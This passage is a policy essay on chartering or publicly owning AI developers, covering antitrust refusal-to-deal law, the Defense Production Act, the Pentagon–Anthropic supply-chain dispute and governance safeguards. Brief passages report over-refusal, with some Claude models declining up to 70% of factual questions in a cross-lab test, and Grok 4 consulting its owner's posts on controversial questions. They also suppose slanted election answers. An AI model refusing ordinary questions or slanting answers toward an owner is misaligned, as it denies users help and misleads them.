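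Nvidia's suppliers may already be taking a larger share of its revenue. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% next quarter. If the margin is 71.5%, its direct cost per dollar of sales will have risen by about 13%. Higher supplier prices are a likely cause, though a change in product mix could have the same effect. A cap on Nvidia would leave memory makers in South Korea and fabricators in Taiwan free to take more.

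### What antitrust law says about refusing a customer

American companies can normally choose their customers. Colgate, a soap maker, refused to sell to dealers who undercut its suggested prices, and in 1919 the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer acting alone may do this. The Court made an exception for a company that intends to create or maintain a monopoly. Under *Colgate*, a chip maker could refuse to supply the body because it disliked the charter. It couldn't agree with other chip makers to refuse together, because a joint boycott is usually illegal.

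*Otter Tail* (1973) applied the monopoly exception. Otter Tail Power sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns decided to set up their own systems, it refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other suppliers' power over its lines. The Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against the company because it had used its control of transmission to protect its retail monopoly. A public compute corporation would be in a similar position to those towns if it bought from a company it wanted to replace. The precedent would be most useful against Google, which makes chips and also rents out compute, if Google refused to sell the corporation chips in order to protect its cloud business. The corporation would still have to show that Google had monopoly power, which is doubtful while several clouds compete. A chip maker with no cloud business to protect would be even harder to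 sue.

A federal appeals court set out a broader test in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), after AT&T refused to connect MCI, a long-distance rival, to its local telephone networks. Under this "essential facilities" doctrine, the plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor can't reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist refused to let the competitor use it, and that sharing was feasible.

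A case against Nvidia would have trouble meeting all four requirements. Nvidia supplies just over 60% of AI computing power, and a famous 1945 opinion called it doubtful whether 60% to 64% of a market amounts to a monopoly. Google and Amazon have built their own chips. The body would mostly be Nvidia's customer, not its competitor. During a shortage, Nvidia could say it had no chips to spare.

In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of the four ski mountains at Aspen withdrew from a joint lift ticket that it had sold for years with the owner of the fourth. It even refused to sell lift tickets to its rival at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against it because it had given up sales and customers' goodwill, apparently to hurt the rival. A body formed by chartering an existing cloud company would have a similar history of dealing with a chip maker, which a new body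 would lack. It could ask why the chip maker had stopped selling to it at a price other buyers still paid. This is a modest legal argument for chartering existing companies instead of starting a new one, though the body would still need to show that the chip maker had monopoly power and was trying to protect it.

The Supreme Court narrowed the antitrust duty to deal with rivals in *Trinko* (2004). A law firm complained that Verizon was filling rivals' orders for access to its local telephone network late or badly. The Court threw out the claim, placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of antitrust liability, and said it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine. It worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and require judges to set prices. It also thought antitrust had little to add where a regulator could already order access.

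Under *Trinko*, a claim over a worse place in the queue is very weak. A claim over an outright refusal is stronger, because chip makers sell chips to many customers, whereas Verizon had never sold the services in question to the public. A high price is the hardest to challenge. Charging monopoly prices is lawful under *Trinko*, and the Court held in *linkLine* (2009) that a company with no antitrust duty to sell to a rival has no duty to sell at a price that leaves the rival a profit. A separate 1936 law restricts charging competing buyers different prices for the same goods, but a chip maker could avoid it by raising prices for everyone.

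A charter law would therefore do better to require American chip makers to sell than to rely on antitrust law. The regulator would have to set prices and delivery dates, which judges have tried to avoid doing.

### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950 already imposes a duty to sell, but only for national defence. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier that receives a "rated" order for something it normally sells must generally accept it, deliver it ahead of unrated orders, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. It can't charge more than it does for comparable unrated orders. If filling the rated order makes it miss another customer's deadline, the Act protects it from claims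 for damages.

A rated order could therefore stop a supplier from refusing to sell to the body, delaying its orders, or charging it more than other customers. It couldn't stop a general rise in chip prices, because the Act forbids price controls unless Congress separately approves them. The maximum fine for disobeying is only $10,000, but executives can go to prison for up to a year, and a court can order the company to comply.

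Presidents have interpreted "national defence" broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists uses of the Act ranging from missile production to deliveries of baby formula. A chartered body that trained models for the armed forces would probably qualify, while one that rented chips to drug companies would have a harder time qualifying. The body also couldn't give its own orders priority ratings unless the government authorized it to. A president who disliked its decisions could withhold the ratings, leaving its orders with no priority over those of other buyers.

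The Act is also temporary. Most of its powers lapsed on 30 September 2025, and agencies could not issue new rated contracts until Congress renewed those powers, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains. The next expiry date was 30 September 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2026 bill would extend the powers by five years but set new conditions for using Title I. A body that needed new chips every few years would want a permanent power in its own statute.

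### Contracts, designs and patents

Long contracts need no new law. If the body in the example had fixed the price of three-quarters of its chips in advance, a 40% rise would add 5% to its own price instead of 20%. A supplier that broke the contract would owe damages, and a court might order it to deliver if the body couldn't buy a substitute. But a contract long enough to protect the body commits it to chips that may be out of date before they arrive, unless the contract lets it switch to newer models at an agreed price. The supplier can also refuse to renew the contract when it ends.

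The body could design its own chips, as Google did between 2013 and 2015. If Nvidia sold a chip for $40,000 that cost $10,000 to make, and designing an equivalent cost $3 billion (all invented figures), the body would break even at 100,000 chips, about the number planned for each European gigafactory. But few new designs match Nvidia's at the first attempt, and the body would need engineers to rewrite software that runs on CUDA. It would still need TSMC or another fabricator to make the chips.

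A government can also remove patents as an obstacle. In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T to make it sell Western Electric, its equipment maker. A 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license all of its roughly 7,800 existing patents, including those on the transistor, to American companies. Almost all of the patents were licensed for free.

Martin Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) by comparing how often later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents that the settlement didn't cover. In an earlier version, they estimated that follow-on innovation rose 17% over the first five years, mostly because of young and small companies. But the increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. They found no effect in telephone equipment, because AT&T still bought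 from Western Electric and newcomers had almost nobody to sell to.

Free patents would do less for a compute body than the 17% suggests. The body would be its own guaranteed buyer, but patents don't contain the know-how TSMC has built up in its factories, and they don't cover all of CUDA. The federal government also doesn't need a settlement to use patented inventions, because a law dating from 1910 lets it use them without permission and limits the owner to suing for reasonable compensation. That right extends to government contractors, so it would probably cover a federal compute corporation. If patents were the main barrier to making chips, the government could have removed it long ago.

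### Suppliers beyond American law

The United States can't order ASML in the Netherlands or TSMC in Taiwan to sell to a chartered or public-interest corporation, but it can stop them from selling to others because its export rules cover foreign products made with American technology. TSMC stopped taking orders from the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 because of these rules. Blocking such sales might free some capacity, but it wouldn't oblige TSMC to give that capacity to the corporation.

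The government has ways to press both companies. It could issue a priority order to TSMC's factory in Arizona, though most of TSMC's advanced production is in Taiwan. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the government could threaten to withhold those light sources. Carrying out the threat would also stop deliveries of the machines to chip factories in the United States. The Pentagon has a non-binding arrangement under which the Netherlands can ask its companies to put American defence orders first. This arrangement depends on the Dutch government's goodwill, which a threat against ASML would probably destroy.

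The need for Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers is a practical reason to share ownership of a chartered body with allies, as Intelsat's founders did. If the Dutch or Taiwanese government owned part of the body, that government would have a reason to keep it supplied and a better claim to a say in its decisions.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 an AI company refused the American government's terms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed and mostly undisputed account.

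Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms banned, among other uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance data. The Pentagon replied that no vendor should have a veto over military operations.

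On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company.

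The two threats were hard to reconcile because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger. The government went ahead only with the designation, so no court decided whether the Defense Production Act could force an AI company to change its terms. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), Rozenshtein thought the answer depended on what the government demanded. An order for the existing model would have been closer to a normal priority order than an order to train a new model without safeguards. Commerce Department rules also let a supplier reject a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were such terms. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would end bipartisan support for it, according to Bloomberg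 Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

The Pentagon based its formal designation on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
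| Early ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | For the government, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction in force | Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair process. It also found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or switch off Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The day after signing the designation, the Pentagon had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But the judge, Rita Lin, accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

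The appeals court in Washington had been more deferential from the start. Its April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), called Anthropic an "unwanted vendor" during a military conflict. In September the court held that the second law doesn't require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. The majority thought the Pentagon's fear of a refusal in combat was reasonable. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too.

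The California court had read the same two incidents differently. In its account, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Anthropic had also told the Pentagon that it had no objection to the use in question. The courts also disagreed about motive. The appeals court concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

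On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

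The rulings concerned the government's power to stop buying from Anthropic and to make government contractors stop too. They gave it no power to make Anthropic supply anything. Losing that business can still hurt a supplier badly. Anthropic's unrebutted evidence was that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the second law may now reach domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

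Excluding a supplier works best when the government has an alternative. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. A chartered body that couldn't get Nvidia's chips would gain nothing from banning them, although the government might pressure Nvidia into selling by threatening its other business.

Thayer (2026), who supports the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but reasonably objects to a vendor that becomes critical to a mission and then keeps control over lawful military uses. A chartered body would have the same objection to a chip maker that reserved the right to disable its chips. It could refuse such terms before signing, when it might still have other suppliers.

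### When the chartered body is the one that refuses

AI companies also refuse to deal with each other. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Cursor makes a programming tool that runs on several companies' models. Its new owner, SpaceX, also owns SpaceXAI, which competes with OpenAI. Cursor would have 76 days to adjust, which is feasible because it can use models from Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. Since OpenAI has strong rivals, *Colgate* probably protects its decision.

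If OpenAI were the only company authorised to build frontier models, Cursor could not switch to another supplier, however much notice it received. If OpenAI ended a profitable relationship with Cursor because a competitor had bought it, that would closely resemble the refusal to deal in *Aspen*. But *Trinko* suggests that courts would leave the dispute to the charter's regulator if that regulator could order OpenAI to supply Cursor.

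A publicly owned body might be exempt from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that nobody can sue the Postal Service under the antitrust laws because it is part of the government. The Court noted that Congress had not made the Postal Service a government corporation, and did not decide whether the exemption would apply if it had. The body's founding statute should specify whether antitrust law applies to it.

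A state-controlled body would at least have to respect customers' constitutional rights. After Amtrak, the passenger railway, rejected a political billboard, the Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that Amtrak counts as part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because the government had created it by special law for public purposes and kept the permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A corporation set up the same way couldn't cut off a newspaper for criticising the president, though a private company with a charter and three public-interest directors probably could, unless the charter forbade it.

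A duty to serve would prevent most of these refusals, but it would also apply when the customer is the military. Anthropic could keep its two restrictions, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, because it was free to refuse the Pentagon's terms and lose the contract. A chartered monopoly with a duty to serve every lawful customer would have to supply the Pentagon for those uses wherever they were legal, unless Congress had written the restrictions into the charter.

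## Who would control a corporation with this much power?

Whoever controls a chartered AI monopoly decides who can use frontier AI and what it will do for them. A government could use that power against its opponents, or the corporation could capture the officials who regulate it. Its managers could escape supervision altogether, and its private owners could keep the profits while the public covered the losses.

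### Punishing opponents

A government can pressure a company without closing it if the company regularly needs permission to operate. In September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating the Watergate break-in, President Nixon told aides that the paper would have "damnable" problems renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included some of his political allies challenged the licences of the Post's two Florida stations. The Post kept both after an expensive legal fight.

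Representative Jayapal's charters would come up for reapproval every ten years, which would give politicians a similar hold over AI companies. If the corporation were publicly owned, an official could interfere more directly, by moving a hostile newspaper to the back of the queue for chips, searching a campaign's conversations with a chatbot, or having engineers adjust the model's answers about an election. A slight slant in those answers could go unnoticed for years, though people would quickly notice if the model refused to answer.

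Some critics see such pressure behind OpenAI's reported offer of a 5% stake to the government. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes it as President Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking AI companies. The article is an opinion piece with no direct evidence of a threat, though it quotes a CNBC report that OpenAI hoped to defuse political pressure in Washington.

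### Capturing the regulator

A regulated company cares far more about a regulator's decision than its customers do. Suppose a data centre sells 3.5 billion chip-hours a year and the regulator lets it charge an extra 10 cents per chip-hour. The owner gains $350 million. If a million businesses share the cost equally, each pays $350, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The owner also has the cost data that the regulator needs, and can offer the regulator's staff better-paid jobs.

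In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer and future US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new federal railway commission. He thought it would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and would come to share the railways' view over time. An AI regulator would be easier to capture if it oversaw only one developer, because it would have no other developer's figures to compare and its experts would have only one likely employer in the field.

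### Managers who answer to no one

Public ownership removes the shareholders who profit from capture, but it can leave managers unsupervised. In 1940 Congress allowed the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, to create new corporations without seeking approval for each one. One of them, the Metals Reserve Company, then created several subsidiaries of its own. By 1945 government auditors counted 58 federal corporations with $29.6 billion in assets, and couldn't identify the law that had authorised one of them, according to the Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Congress responded that year by requiring audits and annual budgets. It later exempted several new corporations from those controls, beginning with Comsat in 1962.

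Financial independence makes a public corporation harder to supervise. Robert Moses ran New York's Triborough Bridge Authority from the mid-1930s until 1968 without winning an election. Tolls paid for his projects, so he didn't need the legislature's money, and his contracts with bondholders limited what the legislature could change. If a compute corporation were funded by its customers, Congress would likewise lose control over its funding, the easiest way to supervise it.

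### Fannie Mae

The federal government chartered Fannie Mae in 1938 to buy mortgages from lenders, who could then make new loans. In 1968 Congress left one part of it in the government and turned the other into a shareholder-owned company with a federal charter and the Fannie Mae name. The charter exempted the company from state and local income taxes and gave it access to a $2.25 billion credit line at the Treasury. The president appointed five of its eighteen directors.

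Fannie Mae told investors that the government did not guarantee its bonds. Investors expected a rescue anyway, so they accepted lower interest. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that federal backing was worth $6.5 billion in 1995 to Fannie Mae and its smaller rival, Freddie Mac. Home buyers received about $4.4 billion of this through cheaper mortgages, and the companies kept the rest.

An expected rescue also encourages bad bets. Suppose a chartered company owns $40 billion of data centres, with $4 billion from shareholders and the rest from lenders. It considers a bet on a new type of chip that has an even chance of gaining $10 billion or losing $12 billion. On average the bet loses $1 billion. But shareholders can lose only their $4 billion, so their average gain is

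0.5 × $10 billion − 0.5 × $4 billion = $3 billion

The other $8 billion of any loss falls on the lenders, or on taxpayers if the government steps in. Lenders who expected to bear that loss would charge more or refuse to lend, but lenders who expect a rescue have little reason to do either. If shareholders had put in $20 billion, they would bear the whole loss and reject the bet.

At the end of 2007, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had about $83 billion of capital behind $5.2 trillion of debt and guarantees, a ratio of 1.6%. Fannie Mae had fought hard to keep its regulator weak. Congress had to approve the regulator's budget every year, and the regulator later reported that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had tried to get its funding cut until its director was replaced. Jayapal's authority would be funded by charter fees, but this would protect it from the same tactic only if Congress let it spend the fees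 without annual approval.

When house prices fell, the government put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship, a form of federal control, in September 2008. The Treasury paid about $120 billion to Fannie Mae and $72 billion to Freddie Mac. By 2019 the companies had paid it about $301 billion in dividends, more than it had put in. But taxpayers had taken on an enormous risk without charging for it beforehand. Shareholders lost most of their money in the crash but kept the dividends from the good years. The companies' ordinary bondholders got all their money back.

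A chartered AI monopoly could end up in the same position if hospitals, banks and the army all depended on it. Techdirt asks how the government would protect the public if it took stakes in AI companies and their share prices then fell. A charter could reduce the risk by requiring shareholders to put up much more of the capital, or by charging the company for the government's backing.

### Three objections to government control

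In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects to both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships). He argues that both assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He sees markets as a process of discovery, in which firms try many ideas and find out which work. Officials who co-owned AI companies would have to choose which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. He prefers broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

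His argument is strong against a single authorised project but weak against a passive 5% holding, because shareholders with little or no vote don't choose technical solutions. The Cato Institute (2026) gives a reason to worry about small stakes too. It argues that once the government owns shares, the only remaining dispute is over who uses the power and for what purpose. It says President Trump's purchases helped set the precedent for Senator Sanders's much larger plan.

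David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, is more worried about political control. In *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, Ma (2026) quotes his warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress. Sacks thinks conservatives should fear a "central government AI" even more than a central bank digital currency. He says such a system could rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity, watch Americans on a massive scale and make benefits depend on approved behaviour.

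The plausibility of Sacks's prediction depends on what the government owns. A corporation that only rents out chips can refuse a customer, but it doesn't train the customer's model. A state-owned monopoly whose model screened benefit claims and answered most people's questions would have the powers he describes.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met a certifier's standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough. Certification would apply to whole companies instead of individual models, because developers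 update their models almost every week.

Ball's plan would give a hostile government less to seize, since certifiers would not allocate chips or own models. But certifiers that compete for customers may do so by being lenient. Before 2008, banks chose which agencies rated their mortgage securities, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. Ball includes safeguards against this, but a developer that disliked every certifier could still go uncertified and risk lawsuits.

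Sacks has criticized a similar idea. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports his fear that voluntary standards would lead to a compulsory body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and that open models would suffer.

### Private power without elections

Private ownership can also give one person control of a model. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI changed the model's instructions after the story spread. Voters can't remove Musk, but Grok's users could switch to a competitor.

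MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, consider a more extreme case in which the first organisation to build AGI gains such a large lead that it effectively governs the world. This possibility makes them favour a government-led project, because company boards were not designed to govern political power and have not been tested at it. If the AGI obeyed the chief executive, that person could become a dictator. If it obeyed the company, power would belong to the largest shareholders. In a footnote they acknowledge that governments face fewer checks than companies and might concentrate power even more. They also point out that a government can take over a dangerous company by force.

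To reduce the risk of autocracy, they want several governments to share control. They suppose, for illustration, a 20% chance that a democratic leader would try to make the project autocratic. If n leaders all had to agree, the chance would be 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.16% for four leaders. This assumes that leaders turn authoritarian independently of one another. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a war or panic that pushes all four in the same direction. The total is then

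0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016 ≈ 5.2%

or more than thirty times as high. Four leaders would still be much safer than one. But the calculation also requires each leader to have a veto, which smaller members may lack in a project with an American majority.

Elections are a slower check than competition. American voters choose a president every four years, while a customer can change AI suppliers in a day. A government that controlled the main source of AI could also use it to influence the next vote. Private ownership therefore looks safer on this point while several companies remain at the frontier. If only one is left, its customers can't switch and have no vote, so a public body that answers to courts and voters looks better.

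### When the Constitution binds a corporation

The Constitution's protections for speech and fair procedure restrict the government, not private companies. In *Lebron*, the case about a political billboard, Amtrak relied on its founding statute, which declared that it was not a government agency. The Supreme Court held that this label didn't settle whether the Constitution bound Amtrak. Otherwise, it reasoned, a state could bring back segregated trains by having a corporation run them.

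Under *Lebron*, a corporation counts as part of the government if it meets both conditions in the table below. Amtrak met the second because the president appointed six of its nine directors.

| Possible AI body | Created by special law for public purposes? | Permanent government majority on the board? | Would the Constitution bind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compute corporation modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
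| A company modelled on Comsat, with 3 of 15 directors chosen by the president | Yes | No | Probably not |
| An existing AI company under Jayapal's charter | No | No | Probably not |
| A company in which the government has a 5% stake or a golden share | No | No | Probably not |
| A failing AI company under temporary federal control | No | No | Probably not |

The last row is based on Fannie Mae. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that Fannie Mae was not part of the government for constitutional purposes, because its conservatorship was temporary. By then the conservatorship had lasted almost nine years. A president could therefore control a rescued AI company for years without making it subject to the First Amendment, although the amendment would still bind the officials who gave the company orders.

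Even a corporation that *Lebron* covers might be free to slant its model's answers. The First Amendment stops the government from silencing other people, but allows it to express its own views. A public developer could argue that its model's answers are the government's own speech, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on that argument.

### The president's power to dismiss

Congress used to protect regulators' independence by letting the president dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices struck down that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because her continued service didn't fit his administration's priorities. The Court overruled a 1935 precedent and held that the president may dismiss at will any subordinate who exercises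 executive power. Executive power includes making binding rules for private companies, deciding cases against them inside the agency, and suing them in federal court.

Chief Justice Roberts argued that voters know whom to blame when the president is in charge, and that so-called independent agencies often end up serving Congress instead. The three dissenters found the history much less clear and predicted chaos, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

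Jayapal's National AI Charter Authority would issue charters and enforce them against companies, so its leaders would almost certainly exercise executive power. The president could dismiss them for refusing to punish a critic. He couldn't dismiss the state attorneys general on the Authority's advisory council, but they would only give advice.

On the same day, however, the Court upheld limits on dismissing the Federal Reserve's governors. Texas Standard reports that the vote was 5–4 and that Lisa Cook, the governor involved, can stay in office while her case continues. The Court cited a "distinct historical tradition" that goes back to the first two Banks of the United States, and an AI authority has no similar history.

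A corporation that only rented out data centres would have a better case for independence from the president than one that also had to inspect other companies or shut down their training runs. The Supreme Court noted that some bodies with congressional charters, including the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, don't necessarily have executive power. But a government-owned compute corporation would be very different from those bodies, so its case would be weaker than theirs. In spring 2025 President Trump dismissed two directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which is also government-owned, and its board then lacked a quorum for months.

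According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require a quorum, a supermajority vote, specific procedures, or Senate approval of appointees. Suppose a five-member authority has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to revoke a charter. At least one opposition member would have to agree, but the president could prevent any revocation by dismissing both opposition members and leaving their seats empty. Such a deadlock would block every model release if companies needed the authority's approval, but none if they could release models unless it objected.

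### How well the proposed safeguards would work

Staggered terms slow a takeover of the board. If nine directors serve six-year terms and three terms end every two years, replacing a majority takes at least two years. *Slaughter* removes this protection from federal boards with executive power, because the president could dismiss all nine directors at once. Congress could let universities or state governors choose the directors, but not if the directors would exercise significant federal authority, because the Constitution reserves those appointments for the president, courts and department heads. Outside appointment therefore suits private companies best, as with Anthropic's trust. Outside appointees don't guarantee good supervision, though. Five presidential appointees sat on Fannie Mae's board during the years when it misstated its accounts, which its regulator exposed in 2004. President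 Bush left their seats empty after their terms ended that May.

Chartering several developers would give customers alternatives. If a government told five developers to cut off a newspaper, and each independently had an even chance of giving in, the newspaper would lose all five only about 3% of the time. But the government could threaten all five charters at once, so their decisions might not be independent. Having more developers also raises the risk of an accident. If each has a 2% chance of a serious accident in a given year, the chance that at least one of the five has one is almost 10%.

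Splitting the key to a model's weights among several holders prevents any one of them from unlocking the stored copy, but the model's operators can still misuse it once it is unlocked. The holders must also be independent of one another. If five federal agencies each held a part, a president who could replace their heads would in effect hold the whole key. Congress, state governments or allied countries would be safer choices. But if six of nine holders must agree, any four can also block an urgent security fix.

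In September 2025, the Trump administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from ending steel processing at a plant in Illinois. The company's charter assigns the veto to Donald Trump by name while he is president. A similar veto over an AI corporation could stop a dangerous release, but it would not protect against political abuse, because it gives the government more power.

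Publishing allocation decisions would make favouritism easier to detect. Suppose 80% of 50 applicants with ties to the governing party get the chips they ask for, compared with 60% of 50 applicants without ties. If political ties made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance only about 3% of the time. Journalists could then look for an innocent explanation. This test wouldn't work for the biggest allocations, because there are too few frontier developers. Some decisions would also need to stay secret for a while. The Federal Reserve, similarly, waits about two years before naming the banks that borrow from its discount window.

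Outside auditors can catch false accounts, but they may be reluctant to offend a company that pays them. KPMG approved Fannie Mae's misstated accounts for years, and Fannie Mae later sued it for $2 billion. Congress has its own auditor, the Comptroller General, whom the president can't dismiss. *Slaughter* also leaves room for bodies that investigate and inform on behalf of Congress. So Congress could probably give an independent auditor access to a chartered body's models, chips and records, and let it publish its findings, though the auditor could not order the body to stop a training run. Such an auditor looks like the most practical form of independent oversight that federal law still allows.

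An expiry date ends a charter unless its supporters can win a new vote. The second Bank of the United States lost its federal charter this way in 1836, despite a campaign to renew it. During that campaign, its president, Nicholas Biddle, cut lending sharply, partly to show the country how much it needed the bank. A corporation that supplied most frontier AI could apply similar pressure by rationing access. Expiry dates are also easy to weaken. The Triborough Bridge Authority was due to close once it had repaid its bonds, until Robert Moses obtained a law that let it keep issuing new ones.

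MacAskill and Hadshar want any AGI project to begin under temporary rules, because people will understand the problem better later. But the project's managers could be much more powerful by then, so a charter would need to settle in advance who receives the weights and machines if the renewal talks fail.

### Mistakes that a rival might catch

Competitors try different ideas and sometimes test each other's products. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models were too willing to help with harmful requests, and OpenAI found that some Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

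A single builder could set up competing teams, but the same managers would control their budgets and decide whose warnings to believe. NASA had no American rival when it ran the space shuttle. Richard Feynman, a physicist who investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. It had also hurried to meet its launch schedule, so having no rival did not remove the pressure to cut corners.

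Supporters of a single builder reply that competition makes this pressure worse. Suppose each developer's main safety method has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, and racing would raise that chance to 15%.

| | One builder | Four independent builders | Four independent builders who race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that every builder's method is flawed | 10% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Chance that at least one method is flawed | 10% | 34% | 48% |

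Developers copy one another's methods, so the chance that all four are flawed is higher than the figure in the table. Having several builders is safer if people can contain a faulty model and learn from it, because another developer will probably have a method that works. But if one faulty model could do irreversible harm, it is safer to have a single builder, provided it uses the extra time well.

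Aviation shows that competition can push a company to rush a product but also make a faulty one easier to withdraw. Boeing hurried to produce the 737 MAX after Airbus launched a more efficient aircraft, and American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the MAX two days before the United States did. American regulators then kept it out of service for 20 months, while airlines continued to fly Airbus planes and older Boeings. A government with only one frontier AI developer would find it much harder to withdraw a faulty model for that long.
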